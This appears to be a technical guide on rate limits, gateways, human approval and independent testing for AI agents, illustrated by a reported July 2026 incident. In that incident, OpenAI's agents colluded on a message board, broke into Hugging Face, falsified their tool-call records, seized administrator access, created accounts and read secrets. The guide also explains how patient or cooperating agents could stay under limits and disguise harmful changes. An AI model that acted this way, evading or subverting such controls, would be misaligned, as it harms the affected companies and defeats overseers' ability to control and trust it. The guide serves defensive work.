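| Make 20 model calls at once with enough budget for one | One call goes out. The gateway refuses the other 19 before they reach the provider. |
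| Send 300 writes a minute from a stopped agent while another works normally | The second agent's writes go through and appear in the log, which still passes its check. |
| Replay a week of normal tasks | The gateway stops none of them. |

The last test shows whether the limits are too strict. A week has 2,016 tasks, so even if a week passes without a false stop, the true rate could still be about 0.15%, or three false stops a week.

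Each control also needs a test with the others switched off, because a working control can hide a faulty one. When Zhang and colleagues replayed recorded attacks, their growth limit usually triggered first, so they had to construct special cases to test the other three limits. With the task budget off, the invented agent's loop that waits for replies should stop after 91 writes. With every automatic stop off, at most 190 writes should get through before a person intervenes. If more do, either the bucket is faulty or the person took longer than 15 minutes.

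## How the controls fail when an agent works against them

The tests in the previous section use a script that repeats the same loop whatever the gateway does. An adversarial agent can adapt by learning a limit from refusals or from documents it can read. If it then stays below the limit, the alarms for full queues, empty buckets and repeated calls never go off.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software vulnerabilities. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other shared information on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*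 (2026), OpenAI dates the break-in to July 11–13. OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

The agents also tried to falsify their records because they expected an automated scorer to read them, though OpenAI hadn't set one up. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found at least 96, roughly 7%, in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its tool calls. All the cases it found were small tests. Its automated search missed some cases, so the true share is probably higher. The 7% applies only to agents linked to the incident. METR found no agent that had changed earlier entries, though it couldn't rule this out.

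OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two mean different logs, and neither report makes clear whether they do. Because METR describes a specific false output in a transcript OpenAI gave it, operators should plan for agents that can alter their own records.

### One permitted action can be enough

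A rate limit caps the number of actions but not the harm each one does. On July 10, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where any other agent could use them. No practical rate limit would have blocked that post. The invented agent could do similar damage with one very large refund or one email sending customer data to a stranger.

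The gateway should therefore check the contents of each action, such as the amount and the recipient, as well as counting it. Kodathala's gateway, which does this, was tested on simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. It blocked all seven tool calls that served the attacker, but also one legitimate first-time payment. Two attacks succeeded against a defence that marks untrusted text to make the model less likely to obey it. The sample is small, but the trade-off is likely to be common, because a list of approved recipients excludes new customers as well as attackers.

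These checks can still miss harm that builds up over several permitted actions, as Kodathala acknowledges. A prompt injection can also exploit whatever authority the current user has. If the user may issue refunds of up to $50, the injected text can make the agent issue them too. The refund bucket from the earlier example, which holds 5 permits and gains one a minute, would limit these refunds to $1,000 in 15 minutes but allow up to $72,250 in a day.

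### Patient agents

The invented agent's bucket allows 40 + 10 × 1,440 = 14,440 writes in a day, while its legitimate work needs at most 11,520. An adversarial agent could do all its normal work and still make 2,920 harmful writes. If it spread the harmful writes evenly across tasks, it would make about 50 writes per task in total, below the task budget of 60.

Tighter limits don't solve this problem, because an agent that replaces one legitimate write per task with a harmful one still makes 288 harmful writes a day. Random checks work better. Suppose the gateway randomly picks 1% of writes for review after accepting them. On average, 99 harmful writes get through before reviewers examine one, and they have a 95% chance of examining at least one of the first 299. If the agent slows down, reviewers take longer to find a harmful write, but the average number that get through first doesn't increase.

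At 14,440 writes a day, the sample is about 144 writes, which takes 24 minutes to read at 10 seconds each. But a wrong phone number looks much like a right one, so the reviewer has to compare it with the customer's original request, which may take longer than 10 seconds.

### Agents that cooperate

A limit on each identity fails if an agent can easily get more identities or if several agents work together. The separate limits add up, as they do with looping copies, so 700 agents, each with the same bucket as the invented agent, could make 133,000 writes in 15 minutes.

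In OpenAI's research environment, many workloads shared one credential for an internal software repository, the service that the agents turned into a message board. A service can't easily limit or block one agent when many use the same credential. Some agents also gained administrator rights and created new accounts, including 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI's staff later removed.

Budgets and automatic stops are also weaker against a group of agents, because stopping one doesn't erase what it has already shared. METR found that agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and that for these experiments some recruited agents that had little budget left. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another with a much larger budget.

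An operator also can't rely on agents to report each other. METR searched its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person and found only three to six, none of which alerted anyone.

The best remedy is a shared limit enforced by the resource that needs protection. The customer database, for example, can cap the total writes it accepts from all agents, whichever accounts they use. Only the operator's system should create accounts, and a new account should draw on the existing allowance instead of adding to it. The operator should also assume that agents could use any storage they can both read and write to send each other messages.

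The operator still needs a limit on each agent so that one agent can't use up the shared allowance, though several cooperating agents can. A limit at one company also doesn't cover what the same agents do elsewhere.

### Delays that nobody examines properly

A holding period also fails if the person who examines a write doesn't recognize the problem. OpenAI's staff investigated warning signs twice before the break-in without grasping how serious they were. On June 27, an alarm led them to an earlier version of the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software repository. They took the repository offline and fixed the weakness, and testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

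OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. The same rule would suit held writes. Once a reviewer questions a write, the gateway should stop the hold timer until someone clears the write.

An adversarial agent may also disguise its actions. METR found agents that described malicious code changes in harmless-sounding terms. Reviewers should therefore rely on the old and new values the gateway displays, not on the agent's summary.

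Language models can help reviewers with the volume of material, but they need supervision too. METR's investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and METR couldn't rule out that it had been deceptive. It would be safer to use a different model and have people check a sample of its verdicts.

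### Controls within the agent's reach

An agent can disable a control that it can edit, so enforcement, settings and keys belong on another host where the agent has no account.

Kodathala's gateway keeps its rules in a database that the agent cannot read or change. The agent refers to passwords only by name, and the gateway supplies the real password only after it has allowed the call. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks based on real incidents. The models that completed the evaluation refused 38% to 100% of the attacks, and no attack succeeded on any model with the gateway in place. Kodathala designed both the gateway and the tests, so the results are stronger evidence that the mechanism works than that it would withstand an agent searching for gaps.

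OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they searched for gaps and got out through previously unknown vulnerabilities in the software repository, which they could reach. A gateway is exposed in the same way because it is the one service an agent must be able to reach.

The operator therefore needs a second control that still works if the gateway fails. For the invented agent, the database could enforce its own write limit and refuse deletions from the gateway's account. An attacker who took over the gateway could change records only slowly and couldn't delete them. OpenAI draws a similar lesson and now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads.

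The two controls shouldn't share passwords or administrators. On July 19, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's stores, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The same day, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. After stopping an adversarial agent, the operator should therefore replace every key it could have read and delete any accounts it created.

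### Approval for irreversible actions

Human approval is the strongest defence against a single disastrous write, because an agent can't get round it by waiting or using more accounts. But the agent must not be able to supply the approval itself. During the July incident, an agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea and the first complied, though neither had the authority to decide. A model that helped METR review a malicious code change suggested that the change was less concerning because other agents had approved it. Approval should come from a named person, through a system that no agent has credentials for.

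As with holds, the operator should define the actions that need approval by their effect, so that overwriting data counts as deleting it. To keep requests manageable, the operator could require approval only for the invented agent's deletions, large refunds and messages to new recipients. The hold and the random checks would cover ordinary edits.

### Limits that vary unpredictably

An operator can make a limit harder to stay under by varying it at random. In *A Randomized Defence of Virus Throttling*, Mowbray, Ananthanarayanan and Joseph (2008) describe a defence that combines several strategies at random and does better than any of them alone. They developed it against an attack on the virus throttle in a particular network device, but suggest the idea may apply elsewhere.

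Suppose the invented agent's gateway stops any task at the 51st write. An adversarial agent can add 10 harmful writes to each 40-write task, or 2,880 a day. Now suppose the gateway picks a secret limit for each task from 40 to 59 writes, each equally likely. One extra write has a 1 in 20 chance of triggering a stop, and 10 extra writes have a 1 in 2 chance. Whether the agent adds one extra write per task or ten, it gets fewer than 20 through on average before the gateway stops it.

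This works only if exceeding the limit stops the agent until a person has investigated. If the gateway only refused the excess writes, the agent could still make an average of 9.5 extra writes per task. The gateway also has to choose a new limit for every task. If the limit stayed the same all day, one agent could get itself stopped to find the limit for the agents cooperating with it.

The random limit would also stop a quarter of legitimate tasks with 45 writes and every one with 60, so a person would have to approve large tasks in advance. It has no effect on an agent that stays within the normal 40 writes and makes some of them harmful.

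### A second account of the run

The false tool calls in the July transcripts are the kind of falsehood that a hash chain misses and a second writer can reveal.

Separate records helped the investigation. METR took 100 messages from the board, searched the transcripts for the actions that had posted them, and estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Outside records also helped OpenAI identify the break-in. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack.

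But agents may be able to alter the second record too. The agents had gained administrator access to the software repository before OpenAI copied the messages from it on July 20. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out. The system that writes the second record therefore needs its own host and keys, as the gateway does.

### When modest limits still help

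Even a limit that an adversary can work around may make an attack slower and harder, which gives people more time to detect it. Williamson argued this for the virus throttle, since viruses spread much faster than people can respond.

The benefit of a rate limit depends on how quickly the defenders react. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A limit that made this take twice as long would have given defenders up to 13 more hours. That is enough time for a team that responds within a few hours, but it wouldn't have helped OpenAI, which took nine days to connect the attack to its agents. A limit would have had to slow the agents by a factor of about 17 to make the attack last nine days.

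OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this claim after it already knew about the attack. If the claim is right, even a modest slowdown would be worthwhile, because it would give staff more time to stop the agents.

A rate limit also works only if it covers all the agents together and the attack requires many actions. Detection mustn't depend on traffic volume, because a rate limit reduces the traffic an attack produces. On July 4, heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents crashed the software repository, which led staff to discover that agents had taken it over. Slower agents might have gone unnoticed for longer. Williamson and Parry's *Virus throttling for instant messaging* points out that throttling works well when a virus's traffic differs significantly from normal traffic.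 A patient agent's traffic may not differ at all, so the operator also needs random checks and rules about what each write may contain.

### What an independent tester should verify

The tester shouldn't report to the team that runs the agent, and the agreement should explicitly include the controls. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, so even a detailed independent report can leave that question open. The tests also need repeating after significant changes, because OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes can together open a gap. The tester should use a copy of the system with invented customers, and check the following:

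1. The agent's credentials can't read or change the limits, the hold timers, the log or any keys.
2. Every route from the agent to the customer database goes through the gateway, including routes through services that several agents share.
3. Extra accounts don't bring extra permits. With the owner's bucket from the earlier example, ten copies of the agent should make no more than 380 writes in 15 minutes.
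4. Reviewers notice harmful writes that stay within every limit. The tester should plant some over several days and report how many took effect before anyone noticed.
5. Reviewers cancel a suspicious write that waits among routine ones, including at night and when its description sounds harmless.
6. Irreversible actions fail without approval from a person, and an approval for one action doesn't work for another.
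7. An unclear alarm leads to a pause. The tester should measure the time from the alarm to the last write that takes effect.
8. The comparison with the second writer's record reveals a false entry and a missing one.
9. The database still enforces its own limits when the tester controls the gateway.
10. After a stop, every credential the agent held or created no longer works.
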